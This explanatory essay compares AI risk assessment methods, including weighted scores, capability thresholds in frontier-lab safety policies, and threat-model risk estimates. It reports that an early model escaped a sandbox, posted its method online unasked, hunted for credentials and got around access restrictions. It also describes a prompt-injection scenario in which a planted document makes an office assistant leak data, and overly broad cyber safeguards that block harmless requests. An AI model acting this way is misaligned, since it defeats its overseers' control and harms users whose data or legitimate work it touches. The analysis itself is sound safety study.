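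One of Stelling and colleagues' criteria is whether a company commits to looking for new kinds of risk, for example through open-ended red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model do harm without a fixed list of harms. All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on this criterion. Most of their policies concentrate on two to four familiar areas, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Amazon and G42 indicate that red-teaming might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of them describes a process for finding risks outside the known categories.

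A general questionnaire could include a similar question, and the answer would at least show whether the company looks for unknown risks. But in a weighted total, high scores on other questions can offset a low score on this one. Risk identification is a quarter of the company score, and the search for unknown risks is only part of that quarter, so a company with 0% on the search and full marks on everything else would still score more than 75%. In the existing scores, Anthropic has the highest total despite getting only 26% for risk identification, because it gets 49% for governance.

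Company rankings also depend on what the assessors measure. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues looked only at commitments in the companies' policies, while other raters also consider safety research and the reports companies publish about their models.

Scores based on tests of the models have a similar limit. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines five tests of whether models refuse harmful requests but still answer harmless ones. One checks whether models still refuse when users try common tricks. The company presents the index as a first step and intends it to help people choose a model. But refusal tests don't measure what a model is able to do, so two models could get the same score even if only one had a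 dangerous new ability. The score also can't reflect how a model responds to a type of harmful request that nobody included in the tests.

### A total that people can only raise

Anthropic has proposed a draft additive score with a partial remedy. It rates jailbreaks, unusual prompts that get a model past its safeguards, by how much they help someone carry out cyberattacks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a jailbreak severity rating in November 2026 that likewise considers capability gains, scope and ease of use.

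In Anthropic's draft, an assessor scores four things:

1. How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
2. How many different tasks or targets it works on
3. How easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into an attack
4. How easily an attacker could find the technique

The sum determines a provisional level from 0 to 4, each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

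A jailbreak that gives even experts a major new ability earns the maximum of 4 for the first item. But it gets 0 for the second if it works on only one software flaw, and 0 for the fourth if finding it takes months of specialist work, which lowers the sum. Anthropic's first example of a reason to raise the level is a similar case, in which a narrow or unreliable technique reveals a new and critical flaw in widely used software. Another is a jailbreak that becomes much more dangerous when combined with others.

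Novelty also raises the score here instead of lowering it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in popular software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else did. The same jailbreak would score 0 on the first item today, because every scanner can detect Log4Shell.

The remedy still depends on somebody noticing the danger. A 0 for the first item ends the scoring, so an assessor who fails to recognise a new ability would rate the jailbreak as merely informational.

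### Why designers keep adding points

These faults have to be weighed against the practical benefits, most obviously that a questionnaire takes little time and money. The roughly 80 questions in an older version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* take 35 minutes or more to answer, according to its online introduction. Gathering the information takes longer, and the Secretariat recommends a team with several kinds of expertise, but a department can still assess many small projects this way. Other organisations can use the tool for free, although one assessing a powerful AI model would be answering questions about administrative decisions.

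Fixed questions with fixed points should also make results more consistent. A Yes or No question leaves less room for disagreement than the lists and ten-point ratings that the hospital teams in Shebl's study produced. Stelling and colleagues say that keeping the same criteria from year to year also lets outsiders see whether a company's commitments become weaker. They found that a company matching the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, which suggests that much better policies are feasible.

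The third benefit is that other people can check the work. Canadian departments must publish their final results, and the results page explains how a system reached its level. OWASP lets assessors record every part of the calculation as evidence, and auditors can work through the same list of risks. Stelling and colleagues published quotations and reasons for all 780 of their scores. An auditor with these records can challenge an individual answer, which is much harder with an expert's overall impression. But the auditor needs knowledge from outside the records to find a question that should have been on the form.

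Another motive is legal protection. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a paper written while the tool was still in development, lists better decisions, compliance and public confidence among the merits of impact assessments, and adds that the assessments can serve as evidence of due diligence and so may limit liability. This gives a department good reason to complete the form carefully, but much less reason to look for dangers the form leaves out.

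## Do capability thresholds avoid the problem?

Capability thresholds remove the need to add up scores. A developer sets a threshold for each dangerous domain, and a model that reaches any of them triggers a response. If the invented 20-item questionnaire had a threshold for mass-casualty attacks, a model that reached it would trigger a response regardless of the other nineteen answers.

Written out, the rule is:

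Act if x₁ ≥ t₁, or x₂ ≥ t₂, … or xₙ ≥ tₙ

Here x₁ is the model's ability level in the first domain, t₁ is the threshold for that domain, and n is the number of domains. The rule has no weights, so a company can add a domain without diluting the others. NIST's "high water mark" for government computers works similarly.

However, a model just short of every threshold triggers none of them, even if its abilities are dangerous in combination. Also, if the tests for one domain miss a real crossing one time in five, good tests in the other domains don't lower that rate. In an additive score, by contrast, errors can offset each other, because an assessor who underrates one item may overrate another.

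### What a crossing triggers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Keep its existing filters, access controls and security |
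| New chemical or biological weapons | Stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend those protections to more uses and brief policymakers on the worst threats |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage, given its autonomy and its access to sensitive assets | Describe its models' behaviour, its monitoring and the risk in public reports |
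| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Research stronger security, log all critical development work and test models' alignment |

None of these crossings automatically stops a release. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, reports that earlier versions of the policy implied Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, but that version 3.0 dropped this commitment. One of Anthropic's reasons was that the old rule gave it a motive not to declare a crossing, which could bring very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Any threshold with serious consequences has this problem if the developer decides whether a model has crossed it.

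OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" in a domain must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject them. The group also reviews a report on how well the safeguards work and judges how much risk remains, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

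At OpenAI, low scores in other domains can't offset crossing a capability threshold, but a competitor's release might. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. One argument for this approach is that withholding a second such model prevents little additional harm. However, the approach also means the least careful company can lower the standard for the rest.

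Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets them for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its early warning tests are supposed to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels.

### Lists that keep changing

A threshold can only catch a danger in a domain that somebody has put on the list. The companies write their own lists and revise them often. Anthropic has made these changes since it published its first policy in 2023:

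- **October 2024:** It added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI development. It also turned an older threshold, for models that can copy themselves and adapt without human help, into a "checkpoint" that only prompts further testing.
- **March 2025:** It added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state with moderate resources to develop weapons, and split the one for AI research in two.
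- **February 2026:** It added sabotage, merged the two AI research thresholds, and removed radiological and nuclear weapons along with all references to cyber operations.
- **April to July 2026:** It reworded the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons once and the one for automated research twice.

OpenAI took manipulation off its list in April 2025. It said it would deal with the problem through its terms of service, by restricting political uses and watching for violations after release. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks. Yet OpenAI includes harmful manipulation among the risks in a separate framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

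Frequent revision isn't necessarily a fault, since the alternative is to keep a list the company no longer believes in. But what goes on the list depends on more than danger. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now the company tests only for AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. That is a sensible use of limited staff time, though a company that chooses its tests this way may know least about the fields that are hard to assess.

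The policy's list of four dangers is also only a minimum. Anthropic must explain in its regular Risk Reports how it chooses which dangers to analyse, but it does not have to set a threshold for any danger beyond those four.

### The Claude Mythos Preview case

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which does not refer to cyber operations, took effect on 24 February 2026. That day, Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later did well in the UK's simulated network attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes what happened next.

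Anthropic had been worried enough about the model's general abilities to hold a 24-hour review before this internal release, its first such review, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. In later testing, the model showed what Anthropic calls "a striking leap" in cyber capabilities. With very little human guidance, it could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks that used them.

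One of the tests used bugs in version 147 of the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leading model, had found ways to crash the browser but had turned the bugs into a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then built a formal test from 50 groups of these crashes and gave each model five attempts per group. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences. Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. It almost always used the same two bugs, which it identified whichever crash it started from. When the testers removed those two bugs, it still beat the older models. Mythos Preview used four different bugs to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 used one, unreliably.

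The change was much smaller on CyberGym, a broader test in which a model must reproduce 1,507 known flaws from a short description of each. The score rose from 67% to 83%. The ability that worried Anthropic had gone from almost absent to dependable, but a reader who saw only the CyberGym score would have thought Mythos Preview was a good step forward.

The model failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated computer for running untrusted software).

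On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public. Instead, it gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws first. In a footnote, Anthropic says the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

In the same document, Anthropic assesses the model against the policy's four thresholds and concludes that catastrophic risks "remain low". None of the four categories covers the danger that kept the model off the market. Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk from new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. It rated the risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier models, and found that the model had not reached the threshold for automated research.

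### Did the list fail, or did judgement work?

A critic of thresholds can fairly say that the list did not cover the danger. Anthropic's policy would have allowed it to sell access to Mythos Preview to anyone, and outsiders could not have accused it of breaking a promise, because it had made none about hacking. A company with less cash or a closer competitor might have decided differently under the same policy.

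The omission mattered less than its timing suggests. Williams and Freund point out that cyber operations had never been a formal category in Anthropic's policy, only a capability under "active assessment". The previous version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough from the existing thresholds. None of those thresholds was for hacking, so that version would not have required Anthropic to withhold the model either. Anthropic did not explain why it removed the references, but Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to see these risks as unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

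That explanation supports a defence of the policy. Anthropic reserves the word "catastrophic" there for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and says that other documents deal with other risks. A wave of break-ins at banks and hospitals would be terrible but wouldn't meet that standard. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for regulators, sets a much lower standard. It counts as catastrophic the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of financial damage. A large cyberattack could easily do that much financial damage, so the danger from Mythos Preview would count under this definition.

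Anthropic's defenders can also say that the company's judgement worked as it should. Staff tested the model's hacking skills although no threshold required it, and held the model back after seeing the result. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* identifies flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle, and defenders can cite this decision as a strong example of its benefits. A rule written two years earlier might have set the threshold in the wrong place.

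Both accounts fit the facts, but the second is weaker as a general argument. Anthropic noticed the leap because hacking is a familiar danger and the company already had a team and tests for it. The case shows that people can catch a danger missing from one document, but it is poor evidence that they would catch one nobody is testing for.

Their judgement was also less successful before the question of public release arose. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape from a sandbox and message a researcher. The model did both, gaining broad internet access along the way. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Early versions also searched for passwords and other credentials on Anthropic's computers and found ways around restrictions on their access. Anthropic says it did not know how risky these versions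 were when it first gave them to staff. Anthropic has not seen equally severe behaviour from the final version.

The list included this kind of misbehaviour under misaligned AI, but Anthropic's automated tests could not easily simulate the long working sessions on networked computers in which it occurred. Listing a category helps only if the tests resemble the situations in which the model will work.

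### Companies with a cyber threshold

OpenAI had a threshold for hacking, and one of its models reached it. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be at the Critical level. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it was. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, which required stronger safeguards.

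In this case, the danger fell into a listed category, the tests detected it, and the framework specified what had to happen next. But Anthropic reached a similar position without a threshold. By October, its generally available models blocked most cybersecurity work, and security professionals could apply for one of three levels of fuller access (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

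OpenAI's threshold added an advance commitment against which outsiders could judge the company's later conduct. However, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra came close to the threshold. The new rules may be stricter, and OpenAI was also expanding its monitoring, which required about 20% more computing. Even so, a threshold constrains a company less if the company can change it as a model approaches it.

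Anthropic has published four more versions of its policy since the Mythos Preview model entered internal use. These versions changed the thresholds for weapons and automated research, along with some of the rules on outside review, but none added a threshold for cyberattacks.

### When every model passes the test

A threshold on the list still needs a test that shows whether a model has reached it. Anthropic used to check for automated research with a set of programming and machine learning tasks. A model that failed them could hardly replace the company's researchers, so failure was good evidence that the model was below the threshold. On every task, Mythos Preview cleared the level that Anthropic equates with eight hours of human work, and it cleared the 40-hour level on two of the three tasks that had one. Its success showed only that the tasks had become too easy, which testers call saturation.

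Once a test is saturated, a pass is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose that 99% of dangerous models pass a test and 10% of harmless ones do. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 9.9 (0.99 ÷ 0.10), and a failure divides them by 90. If models improve until 95% of the harmless ones pass as well, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.04. Nearly every model then passes, so the developer usually learns almost nothing from the test.

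The same has happened with hacking tests. Anthropic ran 35 challenges from a public set called Cybench, and Mythos Preview solved each one in all ten attempts. In biology, it scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. The previous model had already scored 0.79 and 0.91.

For the automated research threshold, Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into a single index and compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as high, depending on where the analysts divided the data. The threshold is roughly a doubling, but it counts only if AI is the cause, and Anthropic concluded that it wasn't. Its most direct evidence was interviews with the people behind the advances, who said they had had little help from AI. This is also the evidence Anthropic is least able to publish,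 because the details are commercially sensitive research.

Anthropic also surveyed 18 of its staff. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic did not discuss the answers with respondents this time, but suspected that doing so would have lowered these numbers, as it had with the previous model.

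The finding that the model was below the threshold rested mainly on the judgement of one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who drew on conversations with staff and observation of their work. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic (2026) had already written that ruling out that a model had reached its previous threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". By July, it was describing the revised threshold as "difficult to operationalize".

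Subjective judgement has some value here. Dawes found that experts are good at rating individual factors and bad at combining them, and a threshold requires them to judge only one factor at a time. But Dawes's experts had no stake in the answer, whereas a company takes on burdens by declaring that its model has crossed a threshold. Outside review could correct for that, and METR and Epoch AI both tested Mythos Preview before its limited release. But under the current policy, a full outside review of a Risk Report is mandatory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and omits important information, or if Anthropic's oversight trust asks for one. The company therefore has to declare a crossing before the main outside check on its judgement becomes automatic.

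### Would biology tests show a leap in advance?

Anthropic relies heavily on experts to judge whether a model can help with biological weapons. More than a dozen tried to plan attacks with Mythos Preview and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (insights only a world-leading specialist could offer). Anthropic treats a median of 2 or more as a meaningful sign that a model can help with known weapons. For new weapons, at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, must give a 4. Mythos Preview's median was 2, and no expert gave it a 4.

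The median suits ordinal ratings like these, but the rule for new weapons is more questionable. In a panel of 15, four experts could each report a rare and crucial insight and still fall short of the required third. Those four might be the only panellists with the expertise to recognise it. Anthropic treats the figure as a signal and not an automatic trigger, so the four could still persuade the company without meeting the threshold. Ratings can also be too high. Several experts found the model most helpful on subjects they knew least about, and one warned that people may not notice its errors there.

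According to the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic was treating that model as having reached the threshold for known weapons by September 2026. In November, Anthropic judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for new weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that conclusion but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

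The results for Mythos Preview give some support to this doubt. In one trial, biologists with PhDs had to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders counted the errors that would make the whole procedure fail, up to a maximum of 18. The averages were:

- 5.6 errors with Claude Opus 4.5
- 6.6 errors with Claude Opus 4.6
- 4.3 errors with Claude Mythos Preview

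Anthropic would consider an average below 1.8 notable. The groups had only 10 to 12 people, and those with Opus 4.5 had an extra day. Nobody could use these three figures to predict whether the next model will average 4 errors or 1. The Firefox results were also hard to predict, because few people would have expected near-certain success from the next model after seeing two successes in several hundred attempts. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its misalignment analysis.

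A test that detects a leap in capability only after training can still be useful. Detection at that stage was soon enough to keep Mythos Preview from the public, though not to prevent the incidents during internal use. Biological capabilities are harder to test. A tester can run an attack on a browser and see within minutes whether it works, but nobody can responsibly check a weapon's design by building it.

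### When tests exaggerate the danger

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

In Anthropic's own trial of virus protocols, biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than those with only the internet. This seems to conflict with the result from Hong and colleagues, but Anthropic tested trained biologists on paper with a newer model, while Hong and colleagues measured how beginners performed in the lab. Anthropic also warned that a large gap would remain between even a perfect protocol and success in the lab. Together, the trials suggest that good written answers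 are weak evidence of practical help for beginners.

A company that sets its threshold by written tests may therefore impose safeguards too early, which mostly burdens legitimate users. Anthropic calls its cyber safeguards "conservative" and says it is still trying to block fewer harmless programming requests.

However, the laboratory trial doesn't rule out that AI helps novices. Suppose the groups were equal in size and 5% of people without AI would finish the tasks. The trial would then have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised that figure to about 20%, so it could easily have missed a doubling to 10%. The models in the trial were also more than a year old when Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.2.

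The trial was also designed to measure the effect on a typical novice, but a tail risk may depend on a very unusual one. If AI makes the decisive difference for one novice in 1,000, a group of 76 has about a 93% chance of including no such person. A million novices would include about 1,000 such people, though perhaps none of them would want to build a weapon.

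## How does an assessment built on threat models work?

How much harm people will do with a model depends on its abilities, but also on how many people want to attack, how often they try, what else they need and how much damage a successful attack causes, so testing the model's abilities is not enough. An assessor who works from threat models estimates these things separately and calculates the risk from them. Engineers call the general approach probabilistic risk assessment. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) reports that it became prominent during the Apollo space programme and that the nuclear and chemical industries also use it.

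### Fault trees and event trees

The approach rests on Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk as a list of scenarios with their likelihoods and consequences. Written out, it is a set of triplets:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Here s₁ is a description of the first scenario, p₁ is its likelihood and x₁ is the damage it would do.

Engineers fill in the list with two kinds of diagram. In an event tree, they start with something going wrong and follow what could happen next. In a fault tree, they start with an outcome they fear and work back to its possible causes.

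Suppose a fire starts in a warehouse once in ten years on average. The event tree has four branches, because the alarm works or fails and the sprinklers work or fail. If the alarm fails 10% of the time and the sprinklers 3% of the time, the branch where both fail has a frequency of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.0003 a year, or about once in 3,300 years.

The 3% comes from a fault tree. The sprinklers fail if someone has left the valve shut (2%), or if the water mains lose pressure (5%) and the backup pump also fails (20%). The engineer multiplies the two chances joined by "and" to get 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The engineer then combines the two causes joined by "or" by subtracting the chance that neither occurs from 1, which gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.03.

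The owner can therefore use the failure rates of parts that have often failed to estimate the frequency of a disaster that has never happened. But the multiplication is only correct if the failures are independent. If one power cut would silence the alarm and stop the pump, they will fail together more often than calculated, so the engineer has to add the power cut to both trees as a shared cause.

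Regulators can set limits in the same units. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation authority's rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must happen less than once per billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours, so a manufacturer can't prove compliance by counting crashes.

AI is harder to analyse this way. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers with known failure rates, but Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a neural network can't be divided into parts like these. When the danger is misuse, assessors can divide up the attack instead of the model.

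### From scenarios to a baseline

SaferAI, a research organisation, published a six-step method of this kind in December 2025 and has tested it mainly on cyberattacks.

Assessors first choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues' lists of attackers, targets and methods give 560 combinations. Assessors then drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking a well-guarded defence network, and favour attacks that are already common and that AI is likely to make easier.

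The second step is to break each scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of completing each step, and the damage from a successful attack. How finely to divide an attack is a matter of judgement. Narrow steps are easier for experts to estimate and easier to match to a test of one skill. But a broad step can include methods that a more detailed breakdown would leave out. For example, an expert estimating whether a state's hackers would get into a network can allow for every way in.

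Suppose 100 criminal groups each try a certain attack twice a year. To succeed, a group must get into a company's network (probability 0.5), gain an administrator's rights (0.4), reach the backups (0.2) and destroy them before anyone notices (0.1). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Each successful attack does $50 million of damage.

- Attempts: 100 × 2 = 200 a year
- Chance that an attempt succeeds: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004
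- Successful attacks: 200 × 0.004 = 0.8 a year
- Expected loss: 0.8 × $50 million = $40 million a year

If an AI system raises the last chance from 0.1 to 0.5, the expected loss rises to $200 million. If it also draws in another 100 groups and gives every group time for three attempts instead of two, the expected loss reaches $600 million. A test of the model's hacking skill might reveal the first change, but it would provide little evidence about the other two.

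In the third step, assessors estimate every parameter for a world where attackers get no useful help from AI. They need this baseline to calculate uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, that comes from using AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, show how much guesswork a baseline can involve. One of their scenarios covers criminal groups of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. The researchers estimated the number of such groups like this:

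1. The main ransomware services have about 700 affiliates, the individuals or groups that carry out attacks with a service's software.
2. About 200 of these are ten-person groups with the right level of skill.
3. About 40% of those, or 80, go after companies of this size.
4. About 40% of those, or 32, both steal and encrypt data.
5. About 29% of those, or roughly 10, get in through flaws in software that faces the internet.

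The researchers got a range of 1 to 40 groups by using lower and higher shares at each stage. They then estimated the number of attempts each group makes per year in three ways. They calculated 150 from the working time available, and 350 from known successes by assuming that one attempt in ten succeeds. The third estimate was 400, the number a group would need for one ransom payment a month, which the researchers thought might keep its members motivated. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

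The best guesses imply 2,000 attempts a year. The two low figures together imply 75, and the two high figures 20,000, although the two estimates are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

A domain expert reviews each baseline. To check that reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one person, and spotting a planted error is easier than knowing the true value.

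### Turning test scores into uplift

Nobody can observe how often criminals would succeed with a model they don't have yet, so the fourth step is to pick indicators, which are measurements of the model that can stand in for that evidence. Trials with human participants are more informative than benchmarks, but they are expensive and each one covers a single model, so SaferAI uses benchmarks.

A suitable benchmark must still be too hard for the best models, and assessors must be able to rank its tasks by difficulty. The researchers looked at 24 benchmarks for the cyber study and used two. Cybench's tasks come from hacking competitions, and BountyBench's come from real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither measures the ability to deceive people, so the experts had to extrapolate from technical skill for steps such as negotiating a ransom.

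In the fifth step, experts link the benchmark to the attack by answering questions such as "If this were the hardest task an AI system could reliably do, what chance would a group using the system have of getting into the network?" This structured way of getting numbers from specialists is called expert elicitation. SaferAI follows the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then answer alone again.

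For each question, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies within the range. Asking for all four is meant to reduce overconfidence. The ransomware scenario had ten parameters and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to answer 50 questions twice. To save effort, the researchers skip any step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time.

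### Combining the estimates

The last step is to combine the estimates. Multiplying the best guesses would usually give too low a figure, because experts tend to give the most likely value, which can be well below the average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues fit a curve called a PERT distribution, whose average is:

μ = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

Here a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. If there could be anywhere from 20 to 400 criminal groups and 100 is most likely, the average is about 137.

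A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. One run might use 70 groups, 3 attempts each, chances of success at the four steps of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and damage of $40 million, for an expected loss of about $30 million a year. The next might use 150 groups, 2 attempts each, chances of 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and damage of $60 million, for an expected loss of $270 million a year. Each run uses only one expert's answers, so it never combines one expert's low figure for attackers with another's high figure for damage.

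The spread of the results shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly loss, but not how much worse than average a single year could be. To estimate that, an assessor has to model damage that varies from one attack to the next.

In the invented example, suppose that 90% of successful attacks cost $5 million, 9% cost $150 million and 1% cost $3.2 billion. The average is still $50 million, so the expected yearly loss doesn't change. The chances of a bad year change a lot:

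| | Every attack costs $50 million | Damage varies |
|---|---|---|
| **Last step at 0.1** | | |
| Expected yearly loss | $40 million | $40 million |
| Chance of losing $100 million or more | 19% | 8% |
| Chance of losing $1 billion or more | practically zero | 0.8% |
| **Last step at 0.5** | | |
| Expected yearly loss | $200 million | $200 million |
| Chance of losing $100 million or more | 91% | 33% |
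| Chance of losing $1 billion or more | less than 1 in 100 million | 3.9% |

When damage varies, losses are below the expected loss in most years and far above it in a few. With the last step at 0.5, losses in the median year are $25 million, one-eighth of the expected loss, and the most damaging 1% of attacks account for 64% of the expected loss.

SaferAI's published simulations cover the first kind of uncertainty, about the average. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling the tail separately.

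### What the cyber study estimated

The cyber study covers nine scenarios, from an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments to a state agency that steals missile designs. Two involve sabotage of electricity networks. The researchers compared three cases: one without useful AI, one with the best AI of autumn 2025, and one where AI could do every task in both benchmarks. The third case was hypothetical at the time, but Cybench has since become too easy for the best models.

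The AI of 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The proportional increase was largest for the amateur invoice fraud, because models were already good at researching targets and writing personal emails. The estimates were considerably higher still for AI that could complete both benchmarks. The increases came mainly from additional attackers in some scenarios, and from better chances of success or greater damage per attack in others.

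The two exceptions were espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, where AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. This was partly because a mediocre assistant could mislead or slow down skilled attackers. The rest of the effect arose because the simulated experts behind these figures often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. This means overconfidence alone can make risk appear to fall. In the PERT example, narrowing the range from 20–400 to 60–140 lowers the average from 137 to 100, even though the most likely value is still 100.

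Human experts estimated uplift for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimated uplift for the other eight scenarios by playing five roles, including a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

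The researchers ran the ransomware scenario with both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of completing each step were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the size of the losses were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were all 70% lower, their product would be about one thirty-seventh as large. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

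The human experts also disagreed among themselves, mostly about quantities, and they disagreed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Their combined estimate had such a long upper tail that its average exceeded three-quarters of the simulated values. The tail grew with the AI's ability, which makes sense because nobody had seen such systems at work. The simulated experts' uncertainty showed no such pattern, and they sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI that could do harder tasks. The human answers weren't always sound either. One expert gave a figure for attackers using AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline.

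Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The reasons behind the estimates may be more useful for now. For example, some experts doubted that AI would bring in many new ransomware groups, because the main obstacle isn't technical. The ransomware service LockBit had required new affiliates to deposit one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could reuse old ransomware code without joining a service. A researcher could investigate that disagreement, whereas two assessors who give an item 2 and 4 points may not know what they disagree about.

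### Covering more ground with less precision

SaferAI studies a few scenarios in detail. Wisakanto and colleagues think it is more important to cover many kinds of danger, even if the rougher estimates give only "a mediocre answer to the right question."

Assessors work through a catalogue with four main categories: what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society or nature it could affect. For each feature in the catalogue, they imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm becomes possible. They then look at pairs of features. Combinations of three or more are too numerous to check one by one, so assessors rely on known or imagined cases. They consider both harm from a system that does a dangerous task well and harm from one that does a useful task badly.

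The assessor next traces how each danger could lead to harm, working forwards as in an event tree and backwards as in a fault tree. Working forwards, the assessor might start with an AI office assistant that can add outside documents to its knowledge base. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the assistant later retrieves it while answering a routine question and sends confidential data to the attacker. Working backwards, the assessor might start with the manipulation of a whole population and ask what abilities that would require.

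For the likelihood, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest a short chain:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose the three chances are 0.5, 0.01 and 0.1. Their product is 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. The assessors don't claim that much precision, so they place the result in a band that covers about a factor of ten. Even that band can be too narrow. If each chance could be anywhere within a tenfold range, the product could vary by a factor of 1,000.

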